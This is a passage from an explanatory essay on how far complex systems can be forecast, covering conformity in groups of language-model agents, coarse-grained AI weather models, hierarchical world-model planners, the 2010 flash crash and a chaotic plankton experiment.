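or half a percentage point. Nobody can forecast one shopper's choice better than chance, but about 19 times in 20 the total will be between 49 and 51 per cent. With only 100 shoppers, the standard deviation would be 5 points.

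The calculation fails if the choices are related. If any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the share among n shoppers is

0.25 × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first doesn't. With a correlation of only 0.01, the standard deviation for 10,000 shoppers is about 5 points, so they are no easier to forecast than 99 independent ones. A million shoppers would be hardly any easier.

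When people imitate one another, averaging over many of them may not make the result any easier to predict. Suppose the first two shoppers choose different brands and every later shopper copies an earlier one picked at random, a process called Pólya's urn. After 10,000 shoppers, the first brand is as likely to have a 3 per cent share as a 50 per cent share. A forecaster who waits until 100 people have chosen can do much better. The share at that point predicts the final share with a typical error of no more than about 5 percentage points, because each new shopper now changes it so little.

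Averaging makes ecosystems somewhat easier to predict. Beckage, Gross and Kauffman (2011), in *The limits to prediction in ecological systems*, give the example of a forest, where nobody can say which species will fill a particular gap in the canopy, but the overall mix of species is roughly predictable. They add that averaging works less well for most ecosystems than for a gas, because they have far fewer interacting parts and a lot depends on which organisms are close to one another.

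### A law for conformity

Groups whose members imitate one another can still follow a simple law. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied groups of AI agents that chose between two opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. In most experiments the group had 50 agents, all using the same language model. At each step, one randomly chosen agent read a list of the others' opinions and then stated its own. The agents exchanged no arguments and had no memory of earlier steps.

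Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second, so that 0 is an even split and 1 is unanimity for the first. For almost all combinations of nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ × [tanh(β(m + h)) + 1]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures their bias towards the first opinion.

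Suppose there is no bias and 60 per cent of the group hold the first opinion, so m is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses that opinion 55 per cent of the time, and the group drifts back towards an even split. If β is 2, the agent chooses it 69 per cent of the time, and the majority grows until about 98 per cent agree. An equally small majority for the second opinion would grow in the same way.

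When β is above 1 and the bias h is weak enough, the group therefore has two stable outcomes, and one of them can go against the agents' bias. For β = 2, h must be between about −0.27 and 0.27. More than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs met the condition with Google's Gemma 3 27B, as did about 30 per cent with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. De Marzo and colleagues tested the boundary by starting groups with 95 per cent of agents on the side they were biased against. The formula correctly separated the pairs where the group stayed on that side from those where it moved back to the side the agents favoured.

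They also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. On a question about whether to classify people by gender identity or biological sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the majority in a group of 50, and the change lasted after they were removed. On a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. A group's current majority can therefore depend on its past, even though the agents have no memory.

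The law works well partly because of how the experiment was set up. Every agent saw everyone else's opinion, under random names and in a shuffled order, so only the number of agents on each side could affect the odds. The odds of a change in m therefore depend only on m, β and h, and a forecaster who has measured β and h needs no model of what happens inside the language models. If each agent saw only a few neighbours, it would also matter which agents were neighbours. The law also doesn't cover groups that argue, such as the five-agent committees that discussed policy for 20 rounds.

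### Shortcuts through an irreducible system

A system is computationally irreducible if nobody can predict it much faster than by working through all its steps, but there may still be a shortcut for predicting a summary of it. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such summaries in the family of 256 cellular automata that includes rules 30 and 110. They divided each row into blocks, gave every block a single value and searched for a rule that described how these values changed. They accepted a rule only if, for every possible starting row, running the original automaton and then summarising the result gave the same answer as summarising first and then running the new rule.

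Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 automata. The clearest gain was for rule 146, whose patterns look random. They used blocks of three cells and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. Three steps of rule 146 then correspond to one step of the much simpler rule 128, under which a block stays black only if both its neighbours are also black. This works because, under rule 146, three black cells in a row can arise only from five in a row, so every solid black stretch shrinks from both ends. A black stretch 101 blocks wide disappears after 51 coarse steps, or 153 of the original ones, and a forecaster can work that out without calculating any rows.

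But once the solid stretches have gone, the coarse picture stays white forever, even if the single cells keep changing. This forecast reaches so far partly because there is soon nothing left to predict. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, either. Israeli and Goldenfeld do count rule 110 as irreducible, because it can run any program, but the simplest coarse version they found of it is trivial. It amounts to a forecast that one particular pattern of five cells will never appear after the first row.

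A better shortcut can exist even in an irreducible system. They show this with an automaton that has two separate layers, an irreducible one that follows rule 110 and a simple one that follows rule 128. Anyone who cares only about the simple layer can ignore the other. They found no coarse version for 16 automata, including rule 30, and couldn't tell whether none exists or they lacked the computing power to find one.

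### Forecasting the climate without the weather

Climate is the long-run statistics of weather, and scientists project it decades ahead even though they can't forecast the weather a month ahead. *What is the Relationship between Climate Change and Weather?* (2007), from the IPCC, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, compares this to forecasting deaths. Nobody can predict the age at which a particular man will die, but the average for men in industrialised countries was reliably about 75.

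Averaging explains why a normal July is predictable, but not how anyone can forecast a change in the average. The explanation relies on a distinction Lorenz drew in 1975, described in *Reservoir Computing as a Tool for Climate Predictability Studies* (2021), between forecasts that depend on the system's present state and forecasts of its response to an outside influence. Chaos limits how far ahead the first kind can reach, but the starting state matters much less for the second. A forecaster in January knows that July will be warmer in Paris because the sun will be higher, whatever the weather is today.

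Greenhouse gases are another outside influence. Over time, the Earth must send as much energy back to space as it absorbs from the sun. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps nearly 4 more watts per square metre. Each degree of warming makes the planet radiate a little under 4 watts more per square metre, so it has to warm by about 1 degree to restore the balance. This estimate needs no information about today's weather, but it is too low, because warming adds water vapour to the air, melts ice and changes the clouds. The usual best estimate is about 3 degrees. The average temperature is therefore not quite a closed summary, since its future also depends on details it leaves out. Uncertainty about one of these, the response of clouds, is one of the main reasons estimates still differ.

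*Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared the projections of models published between 1970 and 2007 with the global warming that followed. Most had projected it well. 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations once the comparison allowed for how actual greenhouse gas levels and other influences differed from what the modellers had assumed. This is strong evidence that the models represented the climate's response to those influences correctly. But someone in 1980 who wanted to predict the temperature in 2010 would also have had to forecast how much coal and oil people would burn.

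Scientists have projected the global average more successfully than some other features of the climate. *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) reports that they still find it hard to use observations to narrow projections of rainfall, wind patterns and extremes, and haven't agreed on how observations of the present climate should constrain projections in general.

### Better forecasts from less data

Leaving out detail can also improve weather forecasts. Hassanzadeh and colleagues traced the missing butterfly effect in AI weather models to coarse training data, and they argue that the same coarse data are a major reason these models forecast so accurately.

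They tested the idea on a system of equations, known as two-scale Lorenz 96, that is small enough to record completely. Eight slow variables, arranged in a ring, stand for the large-scale weather. Each is linked to 32 fast variables, which stand for small-scale processes such as those in clouds. The slow variables follow

rate of change of Xᵢ = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (sum of the 32 fast variables linked to Xᵢ)

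The first term passes disturbances around the ring, the second damps them, the 20 is a constant push from outside, and the last term is the effect of the small scales. One unit of time corresponds to about five days of weather.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained neural networks of the same basic design on simulated histories of this system. Some networks received only the eight slow variables, at every tenth time step, much as real AI weather models receive only the broader features of the atmosphere at intervals of several hours. Others received all 264 variables at every step. The networks with complete data behaved more like the true system, and tiny errors in them grew explosively. But their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the networks with coarse data.

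This is because errors grow at different rates. In the true equations, tiny errors in the slow variables grow at a rate of 21.9 per unit of time, doubling in about 4 hours of simulated weather, because the fast variables amplify them and pass them on. In the network trained on the coarsest data, the rate is 2.8 and errors double in about 30 hours. This network has learned how the fast variables usually affect the slow ones, but it has no fast variables whose errors could grow.

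A model that includes the fast variables soon stops predicting them accurately, and from then on its estimate of their effect is effectively random. A coarse model uses their typical effect, given the state of the slow variables. This is usually closer to the truth, just as a long-run average is usually a better forecast than the value on a random day.

Slower error growth may not account for the whole sevenfold gap. After a single step, before errors had time to build up, the networks with complete data already had errors in the slow variables six to seven times as large as those of coarse networks with the same step length. They may have learned their task less well, since predicting 264 numbers is harder than predicting eight. The growth rates also describe only very small errors. Once errors in the fast variables reach their full size, errors in the slow variables grow more slowly.

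Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran a test on real weather using Pangu-Weather, Huawei's AI weather model. Its developers published four separately trained versions, which move forward in steps of 24, 6, 3 or 1 hour. All four were trained on the same historical record at the same spatial resolution. When each version ran on its own from 24 starting dates in 2020 and 2021, the 24-hour version's forecasts stayed useful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version's for only 2.0. Small disturbances also grew much faster in the 1-hour version, and they grew fastest at small scales, as they do in physics-based models.

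This comparison is also weak because the 1-hour version has to take 24 steps to cover a day, and each step adds error. It is normally used to fill in the hours between longer steps, and Pangu-Weather's developers didn't intend it to run for days. It also behaves unphysically near the poles and produces more small-scale variation than the real record contains. The drop from 9.3 days to 2.0 is what one would expect if coarse data slow the growth of errors, but some of it probably comes from these faults.

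Finer detail usually improves the forecasts of physics-based weather models. These models divide the air into boxes and use approximate formulas for everything that happens inside each box, such as cloud formation. The formulas are a major source of error, and with smaller boxes they cover less of the weather. However, each increase in resolution improves large-scale forecasts by less than the one before, partly because the newly included small motions add their own fast-growing errors. An AI model can do without the detail because it learns the average effect of the small scales from past weather.

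Coarse data may also help explain how AI models could learn to forecast from only about 40 years of weather. By an earlier estimate, forecasters would need 10³⁰ years of records to find a past state that closely matched the whole atmosphere and forecast from it. A neural network doesn't need a match, because it learns a smooth rule that also covers states it has never seen, and it can learn about storms in one region from storms in another.

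### Running the weather backwards

The coarse models give up several things for their accuracy, and one of these losses appears when they run in reverse. Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained networks to work out yesterday's weather from today's. This should be practically impossible over more than a short time, because friction and mixing erase differences, just as a hot cup and a warm cup of tea both cool to room temperature. Calculating backwards from the cold tea means magnifying minute differences enormously, along with every error in measuring them.

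A network trained on real weather data kept its skill for 6.5 days into the past and 9.1 days into the future. In the Lorenz system, backward forecasts from coarse data also worked, but those of the network with the most complete data blew up, as the true equations do when run backward. Coarse data leave out the small, fast motions where most information about the past is lost, so the system the network learns is closer to reversible than the real atmosphere.

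AI weather models also do poorly at reproducing the statistics of small-scale weather and at forecasting *gray swans*, extreme events that are physically possible but more severe than anything in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether coarse data also cause this weakness, but don't test it. They raise a similar question about probability forecasts several weeks ahead. If small differences grow too slowly in a model, its simulations may stay too close together and make the future look more certain than it is.

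The concern is greatest for AI models that imitate the climate over decades. Earlier research on simplified systems found that models trained without some of the variables failed to reproduce the systems' response to an outside influence. A model could therefore forecast next week's weather very well and still be wrong about the effect of more carbon dioxide.

### When the average misleads

An average over many groups can be far from the state of every group. In the conformity law with no bias and β = 2, about half of the groups that start evenly split end up with almost everyone holding the first opinion, and the rest end up with almost everyone holding the second. The average is still an even split, although no group stays near one. A forecaster does better by giving a probability for each of the two outcomes.

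More precise measurement may not let her predict which outcome will occur. Suppose she knows the starting state to within an error ε. In many systems with two stable outcomes, the share of starting states whose outcome she can't predict is proportional to ε^α, where α is a number between 0 and 1. If α is 1, halving the error halves that share. If α is 0.1, she has to make the error about a thousand times smaller to halve it. *Rough basin boundaries in high dimension* (2020) describes how chaos can reduce α when it disturbs a slower system with two stable states. In the extreme case, α is 0 and better measurements don't help at all. Chaotic weather could in principle do this to a climate with two stable states. Scientists might then know exactly what each state would look like but be unable to predict which one would occur.

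Statistics can also drift. If a region warms by 0.2 degrees per decade, the average of the last 30 years matches the climate of about 15 years ago, so it is 0.3 degrees too cold for today and 0.5 degrees too cold for ten years from now. Groups of agents can drift faster. De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced language models tend to follow the majority more closely. If a company replaces its agents with newer ones, the conformity law may still hold, but the forecaster has to measure β and h again.

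At a *tipping point*, a small further change moves a system abruptly from one stable state to another. The conformity law shows why there may be a warning before this happens. Suppose β is 2, nearly everyone in a large group holds the first opinion, and a bias towards the second slowly grows. A round is the time in which each agent answers once on average. With no bias, a small disturbance to the majority fades at a rate of 0.83 per round, so less than half of it is left after one round. As the opposing bias approaches 0.27, this rate falls to zero, and then the majority collapses. A forecaster who noticed the group recovering more and more slowly from small disturbances would have reason to expect a change.

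Ecologists and climate scientists look for the same slowing in real systems, but it is an unreliable guide. According to *Predicting tipping points* (2026), studies of early warnings assume that the system is approaching this kind of tipping point. A random shock can also push a system into another state while outside conditions stay the same, and then there may be no slowing to detect. Most evidence of tipping points in ecosystems comes from models. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which sudden threshold responses were rarely detectable, though few records are long or accurate enough to make such responses easy to find.

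Finally, a summary can be closed, stable and accurate but still leave out what somebody needs. Rosas and colleagues describe a simulation of refugees who move between camps. Under certain conditions, the number of people in each camp is a closed summary, and the work needed to forecast it depends mainly on the number of camps and only slightly on the number of refugees. An aid agency can use the forecast to decide where to send tents, but it won't help a woman find her brother, because it doesn't distinguish between people in the same camp.

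## How do models with several levels reach further ahead?

An aid agency may want to predict how many people each camp will hold next month, and also which camp a particular woman will reach tonight. It can make both predictions with a *hierarchical model*, which is a set of linked models of the same system at different levels of detail. The most detailed model predicts the near future in short time steps, and coarser models predict further ahead in longer steps.

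The wheat trader could use three levels: an hourly model of the orders on the exchange, a weekly model of each mill's stocks and a monthly model of the country's whole supply. She passes information up by summarising it. Every Friday she adds up a mill's purchases and uses the total to correct its stocks in the weekly model. She passes information down as targets and limits. If the monthly model predicts a shortage after a poor harvest, she has the mills in the weekly model buy early and starts the hourly model from a higher price. She never runs the hourly model for more than a day or two, so its errors have little time to build up. Her forecast for December comes from the monthly model, which can't predict who will be buying at a particular hour.

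### A hundred short steps or ten long ones

Suppose errors are independent and a model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time. Its chance of getting 100 steps in a row right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. A second model covers ten of those steps at once and gets each long step right 97 per cent of the time. Its chance of being right over the same 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. The second model does better because it makes a tenth as many predictions, although each is three times as likely to be wrong.

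The coarse model does as well as the detailed one if each long step is right as often as ten short steps in a row, which is 90.4 per cent of the time. If each long step were right only 85 per cent of the time, the coarse model would predict the whole period correctly just 20 per cent of the time, less often than the detailed one.

The two models predict different things, since one gives 100 detailed states and the other gives ten summaries. A long step can be reliable only if the summary has closure, or nearly so, and somebody has to find or learn such a summary. Longer steps alone don't reduce the error growth that chaos causes. In the fish pond, a single jump of ten weeks magnifies an error in the starting position about a thousandfold, just as ten weekly steps do. The jump avoids the mistakes a faulty model would add each week, but only a summary that leaves out the details where errors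 grow fast can avoid the growth.

The 37 per cent figure depends on the errors being independent. If they all come from one faulty stock report, they tend to occur together, and the detailed model will be right throughout more often than that. The calculation also counts a forecast as a failure after one mistake, although some systems recover from small mistakes by themselves.

Long steps save even more work when an agent is choosing what to do. With four possible moves at each step, there are 4¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰, plans of 100 steps. If the agent instead plans ten long steps of ten moves each, with four choices for each long step, there are about a million plans. The agent then needs detailed moves only for the first long step, which adds about another million sequences.

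### Planning room by room

In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) worked out a general way for programs to plan in long steps. They define an *option* as a course of action with three parts: the states in which it can start, a rule for choosing actions while it lasts, and a rule for when it stops. For example, the option of opening a door can start only where there is a door, consists of reaching for, gripping and turning the handle, and stops when the door is open. A single action counts as an option that lasts one step, so a planner can mix long and short options.

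To plan with an option, an agent needs a model that predicts where the option will end, how long it will take and how much reward the agent will collect along the way. The model can leave out everything else that happens in between.

The main example is a grid of cells divided into four rooms, with hallways between them. A move goes in the intended direction two thirds of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. The chance that ten moves in a row all go as intended is under 2 per cent, so the exact route is very hard to predict. But an agent following an option that heads for a hallway corrects each slip with later moves, so it usually ends up at that hallway, and its destination is easier to predict than its route.

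Sutton and colleagues compared planning with and without these options. The planner starts with only the value of reaching the goal and calculates the values of other cells outwards from there. Single moves extended these values by one cell per round of calculation, while hallway options covered the rooms next to the goal in the first round and the whole grid in the second. When the goal was in the middle of a room, hallway options alone could not solve the problem, because they stop only at hallways. Using both options and single moves gave nearly correct values everywhere by the fourth round.

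If the models of the options are correct, a plan made from them achieves the value the planner expected. Planners that merge states have no such guarantee, since the merged states may differ in ways that matter. Still, the best plan made only of long options can be worse than the best plan made of single moves. Adding too many options can also slow planning, because the planner has more to consider. An agent doesn't have to finish an option it has begun. Sutton and colleagues prove that it does at least as well if it checks at every step and switches whenever another option is worth more.

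### Pushing a block with two planners

In the four-rooms experiment, the researchers supplied the options and their models, but more recent programs learn from recordings. A *world model* is a learned model of how an agent's surroundings respond to its actions. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), by a team from Meta and three academic institutions, tested whether adding a second, coarser world model improves planning.

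In one task, Push-T, a simulated agent has to push a T-shaped block into a given position. The team took each start and goal from a recorded run, 25, 50 or 75 time steps apart. Their baseline was a single-level planner called DINO-WM. Its world model turns each image into a list of numbers and predicts how an action will change them. The planner tries many sequences of actions in the model and picks the one it predicts will end closest to the goal.

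The two-level planner has a second model, which predicts the result of a whole chunk of actions in one step. The planner first uses this model to plan in chunks all the way to the goal. The predicted state after the first chunk becomes the target for the low-level planner, which works out the individual actions. After carrying out a few of them, the agent looks at the block again and both levels make new plans.

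| Steps between start and goal | Success with one level | Success with two levels |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | 89% |
| 50 | 55% | 78% |
| 75 | 17% | 61% |

The second level made little difference on the shortest task but more than tripled success on the longest. Enlarging the single-level model didn't close the gap, so the difference can't be due to the second model's extra parameters. The two-level planner could also outperform the single-level one with a third of the computing per planning step.

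The team then tested a real robot arm, which had to pick up a cup and place it as shown in a single picture. It succeeded in none of 50 trials with one level and in 70 per cent with two. To fetch the cup, the arm first has to move away from its final position, so a planner that scores actions by how close they bring the arm to the goal picture gets stuck. A target partway through the task gets it past this detour. That probably explains more of the difference than prediction errors do.

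A separate test measured the models' prediction errors on recordings of real robots. The detailed model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but beyond a second and a half, a single step of the coarse model was more accurate than a chain of up to 16 detailed steps. A hierarchical planner gains from using each model over the period where it is more accurate. Even so, success fell with distance for every method, and some of the robot's failures were near misses, perhaps because the coarse targets lacked detail.

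### Choosing what to leave out

Both levels of that planner describe the world with the same list of numbers. In *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026), each level learns its own description. One test puts a simulated four-legged "ant" in a maze. Its legs swing back and forth many times while its position in the maze changes slowly. The lowest level represented both, but the higher levels lost most of the detail about the legs and kept the position. This happened without anyone labelling the legs as unimportant, because training favoured descriptions whose future the model could predict, and the legs are hard to predict over long steps.

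The ant reached its goal 18 per cent of the time with one level and 73 per cent with three. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues tested the two parts of the method separately. When all three levels shared one description, the success rate was a little over half that of the full three-level method. When the planner used the high-level description to measure distance to the goal but still planned in short steps, it succeeded at most 22 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement therefore depended on combining separate descriptions for each level with planning in longer steps.

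A model trained only to make predictable descriptions may keep the wrong information. Zhang and colleagues also used videos of real robots in many different rooms. Because the room stays the same throughout a video, it is very easy to predict, and the model learned to represent the room and ignore the robot. Plans based on it were no better than leaving the arm still. The researchers solved this by also training the model to identify which action came between two successive descriptions.

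More levels don't always help. In Push-T, the fast and slow parts of the scene change at similar speeds, so the higher levels discarded little information. A third level made performance much worse, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples with long steps.

Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that adding a second level can make planning worse. They added one to LeWorldModel, a small existing world model, without retraining the original. On Push-T tasks of 50 steps, the success rate fell from 52.7 to 38.7 per cent. When they instead gave the low-level planner targets from real recordings, the rate rose to 73.3 per cent, so the main problem was the targets chosen by the high level.

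The high-level planner had exploited faults in its own model. It found chunks of action that seemed to lead almost exactly to the goal but passed through halfway states that made poor targets. Compared with chunks from real recordings, these had about four times the error at the halfway point but only a twentieth of the error at the end. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this as a general danger of searching a learned model for the best result, because the search also seeks out the model's errors.

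Caselli and colleagues then restricted the search to chunks similar to those in the recordings, which raised success to 48.7 per cent. Success rose to 64.0 per cent when the planner also chose all its targets at the start and kept to them. At 75 steps, however, the planner succeeded 22.0 per cent of the time when it kept to its first targets and 32.7 per cent when it chose new ones along the way, compared with 18.0 per cent for the single-level planner. These results are for the best settings of each method on one main task, and Caselli and colleagues point out that a larger model had gained much more from a second level. The high level seems to help only if the low level can reach its targets.

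### How far ahead should a model train?

Developers can also try to limit compounding error without adding a level. Many forecasting models use each prediction as input for the next. Developers can train these models to predict one step accurately, or to produce a chain of steps that stays close to the recorded data. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues studied how long that chain, the *training horizon*, should be.

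They proved that a model fitted to long chains also tends to forecast well over short periods, whereas one fitted to single steps may forecast badly over long ones. This favours long chains, but they are harder for models to learn from. Training changes a model's parameters a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error, so it can get stuck at values that no small change improves, even when better values exist elsewhere. In a chaotic system, the effect of a small change in a parameter grows exponentially along the chain, just as an error in the starting state does, so a long chain creates many of these sticking points. In systems that repeat themselves, the number of sticking points grows only in proportion to the length of the chain.

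Both effects appeared in four simulated systems, including a double pendulum and a food web, where lengthening the training horizon first reduced the forecast error and then increased it. The best training horizon was longer than one step but rarely equal to the forecast's lead time. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated climate data, measured sea temperatures and the price of Amazon shares, though the share price results varied a lot.

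No formula gives the best training horizon in advance. The best horizon was longer when the model had more computing time to train, so a developer who looks for it with short trial runs may choose one too short for the final model. The theory also assumes that the system is deterministic and that the model can observe all of it. If a model already has exactly the right equations and the data contain no noise, training on short chains works just as well and is easier.

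A coarse level can avoid part of this trade-off because it can learn to predict a distant state in one long step. For example, Pangu-Weather's 24-hour version lasted much longer on its own than the 1-hour version. The accuracy of a long step is still limited by how predictable the state is at that distance.

### Predicting the result without the moves

When the system contains agents, their goals can serve as its high-level description. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting the *intentional stance*. We treat something as a rational agent, work out what it ought to do given its beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do that. One of his examples was a chess computer. An engineer could in principle predict its next move from its circuits or program, but an opponent usually does better by expecting a good move.

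In the essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky writes that he can't guess the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, any better than those of a lesser grandmaster, because in both cases he can only look for the best move he can see. He can still predict how the game will end, because believing that Kasparov is the stronger player means expecting that he will probably win.

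It can be much easier to predict a chess game's result than its moves. A spectator who guesses each of a grandmaster's 40 moves correctly half the time has about a one in a trillion chance of getting them all. But the spectator can forecast the result from the two players' ratings alone. Under the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, someone rated 1,500 points above an opponent should score 99.98 per cent of the available points, where a draw counts as half.

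A commenter on *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, objects that nobody can predict single coin tosses either, though the share of heads in a long series will be close to half. Predicting an outcome without the steps therefore doesn't prove intelligence. But the grandmaster, like the option that heads for a hallway, corrects for disturbances, and the coins do not. Turning ten coins from tails to heads raises the final count of heads by ten, whereas if someone removes one of the grandmaster's knights, she changes her moves and will still almost certainly beat a novice.

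This kind of forecast works when the agent is capable, the forecaster knows the goal, and nobody can effectively oppose it. If a mill has promised to deliver flour in December, the wheat trader can expect it to have bought enough wheat by then, without knowing on which days or from whom.

If the manager is incompetent, the mill may want the wheat just as much but fail to get it. If the owner secretly plans to break the contract, the trader has the wrong goal in her model, and the mill's past purchases may not reveal the mistake. If two equally rich mills need the last of the wheat, she can't predict from their goals which will get it. In chess, a player rated 100 points higher than the opponent scores only about 64 per cent on average, and in matching pennies, knowing what both players want doesn't help predict the next coin.

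Even a correct forecast of this kind gives little information about side effects. The rules of chess limit how a grandmaster can win, but a company may reach its goal through an option that nobody had listed. The trader could correctly predict that the mill will get its wheat without foreseeing that it will buy the farm to get it.

### Twenty minutes in May

Hierarchical models rely on most small events averaging out before they affect the coarser levels. This averaging can fail, as it did in the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when prices in US financial markets collapsed and recovered within minutes. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (staffs of the CFTC and SEC, 2010) gives the two regulators' account of the crash.

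Traders were already nervous about government debt in Europe, and buy orders for the most important share-index futures had fallen by more than half since the morning. At 2:32 in the afternoon, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. The company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell the same number, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account.

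High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, were probably among the first buyers. They rarely hold many contracts for long, so they soon began to sell. As other buyers became scarce, the high-frequency traders sold to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. These trades counted towards the volume that the fund's program was tracking. For every 1,000 contracts the traders passed among themselves, the program was set to sell about 90 more.

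The program used a coarse summary, trading volume, that lacked closure. Volume can be equally high in a market full of willing buyers and in one where the same contracts keep changing hands, but the two respond very differently to a large sale.

The futures fell by more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Some traders bought the cheap contracts and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many automated systems there paused, and some orders could be matched only with placeholder quotes that nobody had expected to use. Shares sold for as little as a penny and as much as 100,000 dollars. The futures began to recover after the exchange's safety system halted trading for five seconds, which gave buyers time to return. The exchanges and an industry regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

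The main indices closed about 3 per cent down. A forecast of that day's closing level could have left out the crash and still been roughly right, while a forecast of the price of one share at a quarter to three could have been wrong by a factor of a thousand. The small events disrupted prediction at the level of minutes but had much less effect at the level of days. A coarse model can therefore still work when a level in the middle of the hierarchy fails, but it would not have helped someone who had to sell that afternoon.

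Knowing more about the individual traders might not have helped much in predicting the crash. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders didn't change how they traded when prices fell. Someone who had studied these traders over the three days before the crash could have described their behaviour correctly and still not expected it.

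People still disagree about the cause of the Flash Crash. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, says in *Crash Cart* that there was no one culprit. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* lists the mutual fund, high-frequency trading, typing errors and a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, as possible causes, and notes that several may have combined.

### When the agents themselves change

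A hierarchical model can also fail because its units stop existing. The wheat trader's weekly model lists 20 mills. Suppose each mill has a 1 per cent chance each year of merging with another company, splitting up or changing its goal, independently of the others. The chance that the list is still correct after five years is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, the same as for the model that had to get 100 steps right.

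If two mills merge, her model still has two sets of stocks and two buying rules, but the merged company has one of each. More accurate figures for the old mills won't fix this. The monthly model may be unaffected, because the merged company probably needs about as much wheat as the two mills did. But if the new owner closes both mills and sells the land for housing, the country's demand for wheat may change too.

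When an agent's goal changes, the forecasts that rely on that goal lose the most accuracy. The trader expected a capable manager to overcome every obstacle to buying wheat. If that manager now wants to leave the business and uses the same skill to sell the stocks quickly, her forecast will be more wrong than it would have been for an incompetent manager.

Some mergers are predictable. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* lives as single cells while it has food. When the food runs out, thousands of cells gather and crawl away as a slug. A biologist can follow individual cells at first and switch to a model of the slug when the cells begin to starve. She can build this switch into her model because other biologists have watched the cells merge many times, but the wheat trader has no such record for a kind of merger that has never happened.

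## How far do forecasts of real ecosystems and societies reach?

The wheat trader can calculate how far ahead her models should reach, but she has to compare old forecasts with what happened to find out how far they do. Researchers have done this for plankton, social media posts, children's school grades and world politics. Many of the forecasts were poor, or soon became poor, but a low score doesn't show why. The system may have an *intrinsic limit*, which better data and better models could not extend. The forecasters may also have lacked obtainable data or used a poor model.

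Each explanation has its own test. The limit would be intrinsic if someone restarted the system many times from states that no measurement could ever tell apart and the outcomes still differed. If measuring something new improves the forecasts, the forecasters were missing data. If another method does better with the same data, the old model was poor. Restarting is rarely possible outside a computer, so claims about intrinsic limits usually rest on indirect evidence.

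Most of the studies below report accuracy as R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for. This is the skill score with squared errors and the overall average as the baseline:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the forecasts) / (mean squared error of the average)

A forecast with a low R² is only slightly better than predicting the average for everybody. With an R² of 0.2, the typical error is still √0.8, or 89 per cent, of the error from predicting the average.

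### Eight years of plankton

Benincà, Huisman and colleagues (2008), in *Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, analysed a food web that lived for more than eight years in a plastic container in a laboratory. It began with 90 litres of Baltic Sea water containing bacteria, algae, small animals that ate the algae and larger animals that ate the small ones. The container was kept at about 20 degrees, with 16 hours of light a day. Researchers counted the organisms twice a week, and the analysis covers 690 samples over 2,319 days.

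The populations rose and fell over several orders of magnitude, although the conditions hardly changed. Benincà and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast each group of organisms from counts of that group and of its direct neighbours in the food web. For most groups, the forecasts had an R² between 0.70 and 0.90 a few days ahead, but a much lower R² at 15 to 30 days, or 5 to 15 generations.

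Random shocks can also make forecasts worse as the lead time grows, so a decline like this doesn't prove chaos. The researchers therefore compared the neural network with the best linear model, which cannot produce chaos. The neural network soon did significantly better for every group, so at least part of the change in the populations followed nonlinear rules. The researchers also estimated the Lyapunov exponent, getting about 0.057 per day from how quickly similar moments in the record drifted apart and 0.04 per day from a fitted model. At those rates, a small error doubles every 12 to 17 days.

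Benincà and colleagues concluded that long-term prediction of species numbers "can be fundamentally impossible". If the food web was chaotic, that is right for forecasts many months ahead. But the figure of 15 to 30 days also depends on how accurately they counted. If the populations followed fixed rules exactly, counting ten times more accurately would add 2.3/0.057, or about 40 days, by the horizon formula.

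Real births and deaths are partly a matter of chance. When Petchey and colleagues added this chance to a simulated chaotic population, the forecast horizon became very short, however precisely they knew the growth rate and starting numbers. Chance should matter less among the huge numbers of algae in a tank, so better counts would probably extend the plankton forecasts, though by less than 40 days. Other researchers lengthened the horizon of a simple model of two predators and two prey by repeatedly correcting it with new counts from a plankton record of more than 2,600 days.

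The experiment also had only one container, and critics have asked whether small changes in light or temperature drove some of the fluctuations. Comparing two containers with nearly identical communities would be a more direct test. If the exponent of 0.057 is right, the difference between them should grow by about 6 per cent a day at first.

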